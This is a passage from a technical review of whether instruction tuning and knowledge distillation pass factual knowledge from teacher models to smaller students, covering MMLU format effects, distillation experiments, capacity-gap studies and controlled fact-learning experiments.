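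Alpaca contains little practice of this kind, though it may contain some. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite a study that found in the dataset small amounts of material specific to standard tests. Learning to answer the question and stop may also help a weak model somewhat.

A gain that mostly vanishes when the prompt contains solved examples, as LLaMA 13B's gain from Alpaca did, is good evidence that the model learned the format. A gain that remains can also come from learning the format, because solved examples do not always teach it. Five of them moved untrained Pythia only from 25.8 to 26.2. LLaMA 7B's five-shot gain of 6.2 points from Alpaca could therefore still come mostly from learning the format.

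The result for Llama 2 7B is harder to interpret. The base model scored about the same by answer letter and by answer text, so it could evidently already use the multiple-choice format, yet training on the mixture still raised its five-shot score from 46.1 to 50.5. The mixture included Flan V2, which contains many multiple-choice tasks and may have made the model even better at choosing between options. The model may also have learned some facts from the mixture.

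Scoring the model by both answer text and answer letter, before and after training, would help separate added facts from practice with letters. Added facts should raise both scores, whereas practice with letters should raise only the letter score. Another check is to restrict the topics in the training data, as *How2Everything* (2026) did in a study of how-to instructions. For MMLU, one could train a student on teacher-written legal text and then test it on both law and virology. A similar gain in both subjects would suggest that the student had learned the format, while a gain only in law would suggest that the text added legal knowledge or at least helped the student use what it already knew.

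Asking the same questions in other formats, including open-ended ones, provides a third check. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 questions from MMLU and five other tests as multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Each version had three wordings, and a model had to answer at least two correctly to solve the question in that format. Training on multiple-choice questions alone mainly improved multiple-choice accuracy and had little effect on the share of questions solved in all four formats. Training on all four formats raised that share from 12.08% to 19.61% for GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model.

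The researchers had kept every version of a test question out of the training data, so the model is unlikely to have learned most of the additional answers from training. The second result seems to reflect better use of facts the model already had. When a multiple-choice gain does not carry over to open questions, it suggests that the model learned the format. Even a gain that does carry over does not prove that the model learned new facts.

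### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Picking an answer from a list can be easier than producing it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the difference with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known if the model could answer four open questions about it without that passage, including two that reversed the fact. For example, the reverse of "Where did this band first play?" is "Which band first played there?" They put each question to each of 13 models eight times and required more than half of the gradable answers to be correct.

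GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they answered directly and 11–12% when they could reason first. The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions, since a fact counted as stored after one success but counted as known only if the model succeeded on all four open questions. The multiple-choice results do not depend on those definitions. Most models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but reversing the question made it no harder to pick the answer from a list.

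Gemma 3 1B failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27B version. The larger model has more unrecalled knowledge for instruction training to bring out. This is compatible with the smaller MMLU gains of larger LLaMA models, because MMLU lists the right answer among the options. A model that recognises the answer can score without recalling it.

A model can also learn to judge whether a proposed answer is right before it can produce the answer itself. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found this in eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, trained on 150 invented facts that were each worded in ten ways. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

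If the same holds for four-option questions, MMLU should detect weakly learned facts sooner than an open-ended test would, so a flat MMLU score is fairly strong evidence that a student gained few of the facts tested. But a gain on MMLU alone could reflect facts the student has only half learned, as well as practice with the format.

Scores on open-ended questions also depend on answer format. *Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions with explanations. The model's score on the non-medical subjects of MMLU rose from 64.8 to 65.5, but its score on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 65.0 to 44.0. In a sample of 300 questions that the model answered correctly before training but not after, 77.3% of the new answers were in the wrong form or too wordy. With four solved examples in the prompt, the model answered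 90% of the 300 correctly again. Alpaca's negative effect on closed-book TydiQA may likewise be largely a change in how the model answers rather than a loss of facts.

### Wrong answer keys and the top of the scale

Some MMLU questions have the wrong option marked as correct. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes MMLU-Redux, a cleaned version that deals with these errors, ambiguous wording, and questions with several right answers.

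Errors in MMLU's answer key have little effect on a before-and-after comparison. If 5% of the keyed answers were wrong and a model's mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, a true gain of 3 points would be measured as 2.8. The errors matter more at the top of the scale, where a model that answered every question correctly would score only 95%.

Leading models reached about 90% on MMLU in 2024, close to the estimated accuracy of human experts, and as of 2026 the test no longer separates them well. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, replaced it with a harder set of tests that includes MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. MMLU can still measure gains in small student models, because most of them score far below 90%.

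## Experiments that vary the amount of data, the teacher and the size of the student

If Alpaca's only problem were its size, a student trained on far more teacher-guided examples should come closer to its teacher's knowledge score. Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama students of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and the 70-billion-parameter teacher, using nine portions of Tulu 3 that ranged from 10,000 examples to all 939,000.

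### From 10,000 to 939,000 examples

Their main method was generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), which combines training on ready-made answers with on-policy distillation. For each portion of the data, the researchers first trained teacher and student separately on the same examples by SFT. Then they trained the student a second time, moving its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token. Half of this second round used answers from Tulu 3. In the other half, the student wrote its own answers, which gave it practice in continuing from its own text, mistakes included, as it has to do in use. If $D(y,x)$ is the average distance between the two models' probabilities over the tokens of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the loss is

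$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GKD}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{data}}\,[D(y,x)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;\hat{y}\sim p_S}\,[D(\hat{y},x)].$$

For the distance, Liu and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between forward and reverse KL. It compares each model with the average of the two, $m = (p_T + p_S)/2$:

$$D_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,m).$$

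This is about 0.19 for a teacher that splits its probability evenly between two words and a student that puts 99% on one of them.

The table gives the scores on MMLU-Pro and on IFEval, the strict test of following instructions.

| Student | Examples | MMLU-Pro, SFT | MMLU-Pro, GKD | IFEval, SFT | IFEval, GKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 10,000 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 15.7 |
| 1B | 100,000 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 25.7 | 27.5 |
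| 1B | 939,000 | 12.7 | 12.9 | 36.6 | 39.9 |
| 3B | 10,000 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.7 | 29.2 |
| 3B | 100,000 | 24.5 | 24.7 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| 3B | 939,000 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 57.3 | 58.6 |
| 8B | 10,000 | 38.4 | 38.7 | 49.0 | 51.8 |
| 8B | 100,000 | 36.1 | 36.6 | 64.5 | 68.8 |
| 8B | 939,000 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| 70B teacher | 939,000 | 57.4 | – | 82.8 | – |

With more data, the 8B student's score under SFT rose by 20.5 points on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but fell by 3.8 on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the fall is too large to be sampling error. The student may have lost facts, or longer training on Tulu 3 may have changed how it writes out its working. Liu and colleagues give no scores for the base models, so we also can't tell whether the first 10,000 examples helped or hurt.

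The 1B student's MMLU-Pro score stayed flat while its IFEval score tripled. The flat score is weak evidence about knowledge, because 12 or 13% is barely above the chance level of about 10%. The student may have learned very few of the facts the questions require, or it may have learned some but fail at the reasoning needed to use them.

Scores on the science test GPQA did not improve either. The 8B student scored 29.9 after SFT on 10,000 examples and 30.0 after SFT on all of them, compared with 41.9 for the teacher and 25 for guessing.

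Liu and colleagues base their conclusions mostly on an average of five tests, which makes these results hard to see. The 8B student's average under SFT rose from 42.6 to 51.6. IFEval and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accounted for 8.4 of those 9 points, while MMLU-Pro lowered the average by almost one point.

Training on the teacher's probabilities may have raised MMLU-Pro scores slightly. GKD beat SFT in 25 of the 27 combinations of student and data size, though only by half a point on average and never by more than 1.6. Noise could explain a single difference of that size, but probably not such a consistent pattern. However, the GKD students also trained for longer, which may account for some of the gain. With the full dataset, GKD closed half a point of the 8B student's 22.7-point gap.

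The researchers repeated the full-data experiment with Qwen2.5 models, using a 72B teacher and a 7B student. On MMLU-Pro, the student scored 46.0 after SFT, 46.4 after GKD and 44.7 after sequence-level distillation, while the teacher scored 62.6. On InFoBench, the student came within 7 points of the teacher after SFT. GKD lowered the student's BBH score from 29.9 to 19.7.

### Whether anything was left to distil

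Liu and colleagues argue that little remains to distil after teacher and student have trained on the same examples. If so, the teacher's targets should mostly repeat what the student has already learned.

They checked this by training one copy of the student, freezing another and comparing their losses on the same batches. With the teacher trained on Tulu 3, the trained copy's loss was often no lower than the frozen copy's. With Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a stronger teacher that had much broader instruction training, the trained copy's advantage grew to more than 2.

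The check is good evidence that the student had little more to learn from the first teacher's answers to Tulu 3 prompts. But the loss is an average over those answers, so it can stay low even if the teacher is far ahead in subjects that few of the prompts cover. The gap on MMLU-Pro suggests that something like this happened. The student had used up the information in this set of prompts, but the teacher still had a good deal of knowledge that the student lacked.

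The low loss also makes it less likely that the student was too small to match the teacher on this data. A student that was too small should have stayed noticeably far from the teacher's probabilities on the training data, but this one started close to them. It could still be too small to hold all of the teacher's knowledge, which the Tulu 3 prompts did not test.

Distilling from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct instead raised the 8B student's average by about 4 points. Liu and colleagues plot the scores for the separate tests but do not tabulate them, so how much MMLU-Pro improved is uncertain. An average gain of 4 points is a total of 20 across the five tests, and BBH alone had moved by more than that when the amount of data changed, so the average could have risen this much without any improvement on MMLU-Pro. If every test improved equally, the student reached about 39 on MMLU-Pro, still some 18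 points below the original teacher.

Liu and colleagues take the gain to mean that the stronger teacher brought knowledge from outside the training data. They also mention reasoning strategies, which could raise both BBH and MMLU-Pro without adding a single fact. (In a separate experiment, they had a teacher write science questions, a case of targeted data, and the small students' scores on a science test rose far more.)

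### Training towards one ability at a time

If the choice of prompts is the main limit, prompts closer to the exam should work better. In *ReAD*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same strong teacher, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and the instruction-tuned version of the 8B student. They divided a model's abilities into eight, including general knowledge, instruction following, maths and code. They trained each student for one ability, using prompts from the tests for that ability, minus the questions held out for scoring. Each student trained on 20, 80 or 150 million tokens, and the smallest of these amounts is about six times the total length of Alpaca's answers. They then scored every student on all eight abilities.

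Most of the students trained towards general knowledge scored 33 or 34 after 20 million tokens and 38 to 40 after 150 million, so more data did raise the score when the prompts were targeted. It is hard to tell how much of the gain was in knowledge, because the score averages MMLU-Pro with BIG-bench, a mixed collection of tasks, many of which test reasoning.

Training for one ability usually changed the others too. At 150 million tokens, the targeted ability gained 4.8 points on average and the other abilities lost 1.6. The abilities that improved most gained more between 20 and 80 million tokens than between 80 and 150 million, while the harm to other abilities kept growing.

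Cheng and colleagues explain these side effects by the fact that all abilities depend on the same weights. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the score $s_c$ on an ability $c$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta s_c \approx \nabla_\theta s_c \cdot \Delta\theta,$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\theta s_c$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest. If training for instruction following moves the weights in a direction at right angles to the gradient for general knowledge, general knowledge stays the same. Otherwise it goes up or down.

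In the Tulu 3 results for the 8B student, IFEval rose and MMLU-Pro fell, which would fit this account. These results also show why a student may have learned some new facts even if its exam score stayed flat, since losses elsewhere could have cancelled the gain.

Some of the damage seems avoidable. Cheng and colleagues also tried a schedule that measured the student's abilities during training and moved tokens away from any ability that had stopped improving or was hurting other abilities the task needed. The targeted abilities gained as much as before, but the average loss on the others shrank to 0.4 points.

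### Whether a stronger teacher makes a better student

Several studies have found that beyond some point, a larger or better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and it may be another reason why a small model fails to acquire a strong teacher's knowledge.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, found that the best teacher for a given student had about 2.5 times as many parameters, and proposed this as a rule for choosing the teacher. They pruned GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters to various sizes, then trained each pruned model on the original's probabilities. These experiments measured only how well the students predicted text. The researchers then made 3B students from larger Llama models, trained them on 126 billion tokens and tested them on MMLU.

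| Teacher | Teacher's MMLU | 3B student's MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.0 | 28.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.3 | 26.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.6 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.8 | 31.7 |

The Llama 2 students follow the rule, but all of them score close to chance. Pruning to 3B also removes a little over half of the 7B model's parameters but about 96% of the 70B model's, so the students of larger teachers may have done worse because pruning damaged them more. Llama 3.1 8B is nearly the same size as Llama 2 7B but much stronger, and its student did better, which suggests that a better teacher can help when the pruning is about equally severe.

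Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, avoided the pruning problem by training students from scratch on the teacher's probabilities. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. They found that a teacher's size and training affected the student only through the teacher's loss, which measures how well it predicts text. Better teachers improved the student up to a point, after which the student got worse. The students also matched better teachers less closely, with the KL divergence between the two growing as the teacher improved.

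Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap is in learning capacity, which includes both the student's number of parameters and how well it can be optimised. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the best teacher for a student changes with the student's training budget. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, ordinary pretraining with enough data or computation produced students at least as good as distilled ones, much as SFT caught up with GKD on Tulu 3. They also tested on MMLU, but most of their models scored near chance, so their law describes how well a student predicts text, not its exam knowledge.

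Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, went further and reported that a teacher's performance has little effect on what a student gains. They distilled Qwen2.5 and Llama models into students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested the students on 19 benchmarks: six on maths, eight on commonsense and five on following instructions. MMLU was not included. The closest benchmarks were OpenBookQA and the two parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

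Across all pairs, the rank correlation between a teacher's score and its student's gain was −0.01 for maths, 0.14 for instructions, −0.30 for commonsense questions and −0.41 for the harder part of ARC. However, these correlations mix students of different sizes. Only the 14B Qwen teacher taught the 7B student, which had the least to gain, and the 3B teacher taught only the two smallest students. This alone could make strong teachers look ineffective. The maths averages for each student, from distillation with reverse KL, give a fairer comparison.

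| Qwen2.5 student | SFT, no teacher | 3B teacher | 7B teacher | 14B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 52.8 | 59.8 | 63.1 | 63.2 |
| 1.5B | 67.5 | 70.6 | 74.9 | 73.8 |
| 3B | 71.5 | – | 76.9 | 76.5 |
| 7B | 77.8 | – | – | 78.0 |

For the two smallest students, replacing the 3B teacher with the 7B one added 3 or 4 points. The 14B teacher brought no further gain, and it lowered the 1.5B student's score by about a point.

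The smallest students gained the most from having a teacher. On the harder part of ARC, GKD from the 14B teacher added 6 points over SFT for the 0.5B student, 5 for the 1.5B, 3 for the 3B and almost nothing for the 7B. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models gain little because they have no room for more knowledge. But the training set contained only about 300 ARC questions, so much of the gain may have come from better use of facts the students already had.

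The teacher's familiarity with the task mattered more than its strength. When Ramesh and colleagues did not fine-tune the teacher on the task, student performance fell by up to 40%. Missing a few epochs of training on 10,000 maths problems can hardly reduce a teacher's general knowledge, so the students were probably learning how to do the task more than what the teacher knew. The similarity between a student's written reasoning and the teacher's also had almost no correlation with the student's results on most of the maths tests.

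Some evidence for the capacity gap comes from studies that compared distilled students only with each other. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) re-examined an influential experiment on chain-of-thought distillation, in which the student trains on the teacher's written reasoning, and added the missing scores from before training. The students were instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most of them scored worse on five maths tests after distillation than before. The original comparison between a 3B and a 72B teacher had therefore largely measured which teacher lowered the students' scores less.

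The earlier experiment had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which takes away one advantage of a stronger teacher. Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore let each teacher contribute all its correct solutions, and chose 15 BBH tasks on which the teachers were more than 30 points ahead of the students. With 14B and 72B teachers, distillation now helped consistently on 11 of the tasks. Eight of those showed signs of a capacity gap, meaning that the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher. But where the two teachers differed widely in performance, the better one produced students at least as good, mainly because it supplied more correct examples. Most of these results come from single runs, and when the researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds, no capacity gap appeared consistently across the seeds. They did not test knowledge in either experiment.

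A capacity gap may well exist, but it does not explain the 8B student's results on Tulu 3 well, because the student could already match the first teacher closely on the training prompts, and a stronger teacher raised the student's average.

### Distilling in several steps

One proposed remedy for the capacity gap is to start with a weaker teacher and move to a stronger one as the student improves. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a small student may at first be unable to learn from a very strong teacher's long and subtle reasoning, and that a teacher that suits the student early on may have little left to teach it later.

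In *Evolving Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Neural Machine Translation* (2026), a student trained with a sequence of teachers scored 2.3 to 3.2 BLEU points higher on three translation test sets than with one teacher. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations. As evidence of a capacity gap, the paper reports that the student stayed 1.99 points behind a junior teacher but 3.23 points behind a senior one. However, calculated from the percentages in the paper, the student's score was about 30.8 with the junior teacher and 31.1 with the senior one, so the difference grew because the senior teacher was better.

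In another version, the large teacher trains a medium-sized model, which then trains the small student. Yim, Ko and Bharadawaj (2026) tested this in *Beyond One-Step Distillation* with two older model families, GPT-2 and OPT, on about 15,000 human-written instructions. They scored 500 answers by ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order.

| Path | ROUGE-L |
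|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B → 120M | 24.6 |
| GPT-2 1.5B → 760M → 120M | 27.2 |
| GPT-2 1.5B → 760M → 340M → 120M | 24.1 |
| OPT 13B → 1.3B | 26.7 |
| OPT 13B → 6.7B → 1.3B | 30.6 |
| OPT 13B → 6.7B → 2.7B → 1.3B | 30.5 |

Adding one intermediate model helped for both GPT-2 and OPT. Adding a second eliminated the gain for GPT-2 and made little difference for OPT. Yim and colleagues conclude that the quality of the intermediate model matters more than the number of steps.

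The teachers' own scores show that ROUGE-L is a poor measure of knowledge. The 13B OPT teacher scored 29.2, lower than the 1.3B student that learned from it in two steps. The GPT-2 teacher scored 27.6, only 0.4 higher than a student with less than a tenth of its parameters. Such small students probably knew less than their teachers, but they may well have learned to phrase their answers more like the references.

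When Zhang and colleagues placed a 5B intermediate teacher between Llama 2 7B and the 3B student, the student's MMLU score fell from 28.5 to 27.7. The difference is small enough to be noise, and both scores are close to chance.

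## Controlled tests of whether facts pass from teacher to student

To test whether facts pass from teacher to student, researchers check which individual facts a model can produce before and after training. This gives a clearer answer than an exam score, which also depends on format and reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such training adds few facts, a view known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. They held that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training" (quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026), and that later training teaches the model only which formats to use with users. One argument for this view, which *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeats, is that as few as 1,000 curated examples can turn a base model into a capable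 assistant.

Critics took the hypothesis to mean that scores should level off after a little training, and pointed to tasks where scores keep rising with more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave a base model only the superficial part of what an assistant had learned, and the base model still scored lower than the assistant on school maths problems and TruthfulQA. Neither finding shows that training added facts. Maths problems mostly test reasoning, and a model can score higher on TruthfulQA just by answering more cautiously.

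### Training on facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by how reliably a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer short questions about them, such as "Where is Paris located?" They put each question to the model with ten different sets of solved examples, each time recording its top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers.

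A fact was "highly known" if the top answer was right all ten times, and "maybe known" if it was right only sometimes. It was "weakly known" if the right answer appeared only among the random samples, and "unknown" if it never appeared. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

They then fine-tuned the model on one category at a time and tested it on questions about other facts. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Early" means when the model did best on a separate validation set, usually after 5 to 10 passes over the data, and "late" means after 50 passes.

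| Training facts | All test facts, early | All test facts, late | Highly known test facts, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

Training on unknown facts did little harm at first, because the model had hardly learned them yet. Early in training on mixed datasets, it had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned all the unknown examples too, and it gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions it had once answered reliably.

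A simple regression describes the trade-off. If $f_{\text{kn}}$ and $f_{\text{unk}}$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has fitted, as shares of the whole training set, test accuracy is roughly

$$36.9 + 7.3\,f_{\text{kn}} - 8.3\,f_{\text{unk}}.$$

A model that has fitted a set of known facts should therefore score about 44%, and one that has fitted an equal mix of known and unknown facts about 36%. The model already had the known facts and the test covered different ones, so training on known facts must have helped it use knowledge it had stored. The best training set contained facts that the model could recall only some of the time, which is also consistent with fine-tuning eliciting stored knowledge.

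The Alpaca student made three passes over its data, fewer than PaLM 2-S needed to learn more than a few unknown facts. The comparison is rough because learning rates and datasets differ between the experiments, but the student probably failed to learn many of the unfamiliar facts in its data.

Later studies found the same imbalance between learning and forgetting. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models trained on facts about new individuals quickly got worse on the individuals from pretraining and learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing old facts into the training data prevented only part of the damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible reason for the made-up answers: after a model learns new facts, it becomes more likely to give the answers to those facts even in unrelated contexts.

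### Which facts a model learns

Whether a fact is weakly known or unknown also predicts how quickly a model learns it. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the catalogue numbers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (poor coordination of movement). Before training, the model gave the right number for 2.8% of the terms. They also randomly sampled 50 answers from the model for each term and counted the number as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right.

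Each pass over the data included five wordings of every fact. After 20 passes, the model had given the right number at least once for 71.9% of the terms. It needed 2.9 passes on average for terms with latent knowledge and 11.4 for the rest. It eventually learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others.

Fine-tuning can thus add facts that were not evident in a model's earlier answers. But here it took targeted data and up to 100 exposures to each fact, whereas an unusual fact in Alpaca may appear in a single answer, which the student is trained on three times. Learning the new facts also had little effect on neighbouring ones. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 pairs from a second catalogue, the Gene Ontology, and tracked 379 others that it had answered wrongly. The model answered only 22 of these (5.8%) correctly at any point, and some of those answers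 may have been lucky guesses.

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much training a model needs before it can use its knowledge well. They trained five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on questions about places, with a single pass over the data. Accuracy peaked at 240 examples and was up to 14% lower with 1,920. Because 240 examples can't have supplied the answers to a test of more than 9,000 questions, most of what the models gained from them must have been practice in answering.

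Llama 3 8B averaged 57.5% after training on 1,920 examples of facts it knew moderately well, but 45.5% after training on the same number of examples of facts it had never produced correctly. The average gives equal weight to five groups of test facts, from unknown to well known. On the best-known group, the model scored 10 points lower after training on the unknown facts than after training on well-known ones.

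Ye and colleagues then reset the parameters that had changed most to their original values. They could undo up to 90% of the changes without lowering accuracy, and in some cases accuracy rose by more than 10%. Most of the changes had therefore added no knowledge that the test could detect. This agrees with the earlier result that training only 400,000 of Qwen's parameters on GPT4-Alpaca gave the same MMLU score as training all of them.

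### How new facts damage old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 well-known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other well-known facts. Test accuracy peaked at 93% in the first pass or two through the training data, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%, so the unknown facts had caused the drop.

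The researchers also trained only the model's attention layers and froze its feed-forward layers, which earlier research had linked to the storage of facts. The model still learned the question format, and accuracy on the test facts stayed at 93%, but it learned only 1% of the unknown facts. A model can therefore learn a task while adding almost nothing to its stored knowledge. (With larger models, the protection required an even tighter restriction, to a single part of the attention layers.)

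Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 Alpaca examples, with five passes. They used another model to find the examples that contained facts and turn those facts into short questions, then set aside 1,000 questions for testing. The scores below count only the test questions whose answers the base model knew well. To measure general quality, they had a judge model compare answers to 200 requests with reference answers.

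| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Answers preferred by the judge | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| All weights trained | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Only attention layers trained | 47.2% | 86.0% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |

Training only the attention layers produced most of the improvement in answers and also raised factual accuracy, even though the same restriction had almost prevented the model from learning new facts in the first experiment. This is good evidence that Alpaca data can raise a score on factual questions by eliciting facts the model already knows. Ordinary training also raised accuracy at first, but then lowered it below its starting point. Such losses could cancel out the effect of any facts that Alpaca adds. The experiment does not show how many it adds, because the test covered only facts that the model already knew.

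In the self-distillation runs, the teacher was a frozen copy of the student. In the experiment with known and unknown facts, the researchers made the copy after one pass over known facts, then continued training the student on both kinds with a penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities. With the penalty, the student's score on old facts fell by 2 points instead of 15, and it learned nearly as many new facts as without it, so it evidently had the capacity for both.

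Another experiment is evidence against a lack of space as the cause. Kaplan and colleagues invented up to a million places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes as names. The model learned all of them. Adding a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while adding places with random codes never lowered it by more than 4. If the model had lacked space, the codes should have lowered accuracy about as much as the realistic names did.

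The proposed explanation is that a model stores a fact by linking its internal representation of the subject, the key $k$, to an output direction $u$ for the answer. A training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ then changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by about

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the similarity of the two keys. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, Greece also becomes a more likely answer for Milan, because the two names have similar keys. A random code has a key unlike Milan's, so learning where it is leaves Milan almost alone.

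### Training only on what the model knows

If unknown facts do harm and teach little, developers could remove them from the training answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Stick to What You Know*, using the base model Qwen3 4B and 3,468 human-written answers to general requests. They had GPT-5 mini split each answer into claims and write five questions about every claim that required knowledge. The base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the five questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one.

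By this fairly lenient test, 79.4% of the claims were already present in the 4-billion-parameter model. People rather than a teacher model wrote these answers, but the data are broad in the same sense as Alpaca. If the proportion is similar for Alpaca, it would contain few facts new to a modern base model of this size.

GPT-5 mini then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims, or turned them into refusals if too little was left. Becker and colleagues tested the trained models by asking for biographies of 500 people and checking the claims against Wikipedia. The share of supported claims rose from 36.0% with the original answers to 56.2% with the rewritten ones. But the model had become more cautious rather than more knowledgeable, since it refused 252 requests instead of 4 and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

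A second comparison kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data the same and varied the share of factual claims in the answers that were unknown. When all the claims were known, 51.8% of the model's claims in the biographies were supported. When half or all were unknown, about 39% were. Going from half to all unknown also lowered the number of supported claims from 4,268 to 3,680, although the training answers were slightly shorter too.

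Rewriting the data had little effect on general abilities. The average score on tests of code, maths, instruction following and common misconceptions was 68.9 with the rewritten data and 69.8 with the original answers. Becker and colleagues did not run MMLU.

### Random tables for facts, trees for skill

These experiments all trained models on text. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, instead tested what a student learns from a teacher's probabilities. They made up both the facts and the skill of combining them, because the two are hard to separate in a pretrained model when nobody can list everything it has seen.

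Their facts are lookup tables. Each table assigns a random digit to every pair of digits, giving 100 entries with no pattern to work out. Applied to two four-digit numbers, a table combines them one position at a time:

$$(a \circ_k b)_j = T_k(a_j, b_j), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 4.$$

For example, $1234 \circ_3 5678 = 9025$ if table 3 maps (1, 5) to 9, (2, 6) to 0, (3, 7) to 2 and (4, 8) to 5. The tables never appear in the prompt, so the model has to memorize the entries.

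The skill is carrying out several of these operations in the right order. In a chain, each step uses the result of the step before, as in $((a \circ_1 b) \circ_2 c) \circ_3 d$. A tree has separate branches, as in $(a \circ_1 b) \circ_3 (c \circ_2 d)$, so the model has to keep one result while it works out another. The main tests used seven operations, and the model wrote out every step.

Tang and Yang first taught each student 20 of their 25 tables and how to work through chains. They then made three teachers by training copies of this student further, and used an unchanged copy as a control.

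| Teacher | Tables it knows | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 20 | Chains |
| Facts | 25 | Chains |
| Skill | 20 | Chains and trees |
| Facts and skill | 25 | Chains and trees |

The experiment used four base models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. In each run, the student made three passes over 20,000 prompts, writing solutions and training with reverse KL to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. The prompts for the facts teacher included operations from the five new tables, so the student's training covered those tables.

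The skill transferred well. Students of the skill teacher solved 79.1% of trees with shapes that neither they nor the teacher had trained on, while students of the control teacher solved 0.7%. Facts hardly transferred. Students of the facts teacher answered 13.1% of single questions about the new tables, and only 0.5% of chains made up entirely of such questions. Even with 32 attempts at each single question, they answered only 15.7%.

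The students were large enough to hold the tables. Each teacher was the same size as its student, and every facts teacher, including the one with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 100% on the new tables. The teachers learned the tables by SFT, at a learning rate about 33 times as high as in the distillation runs, so the two kinds of training are not directly comparable.

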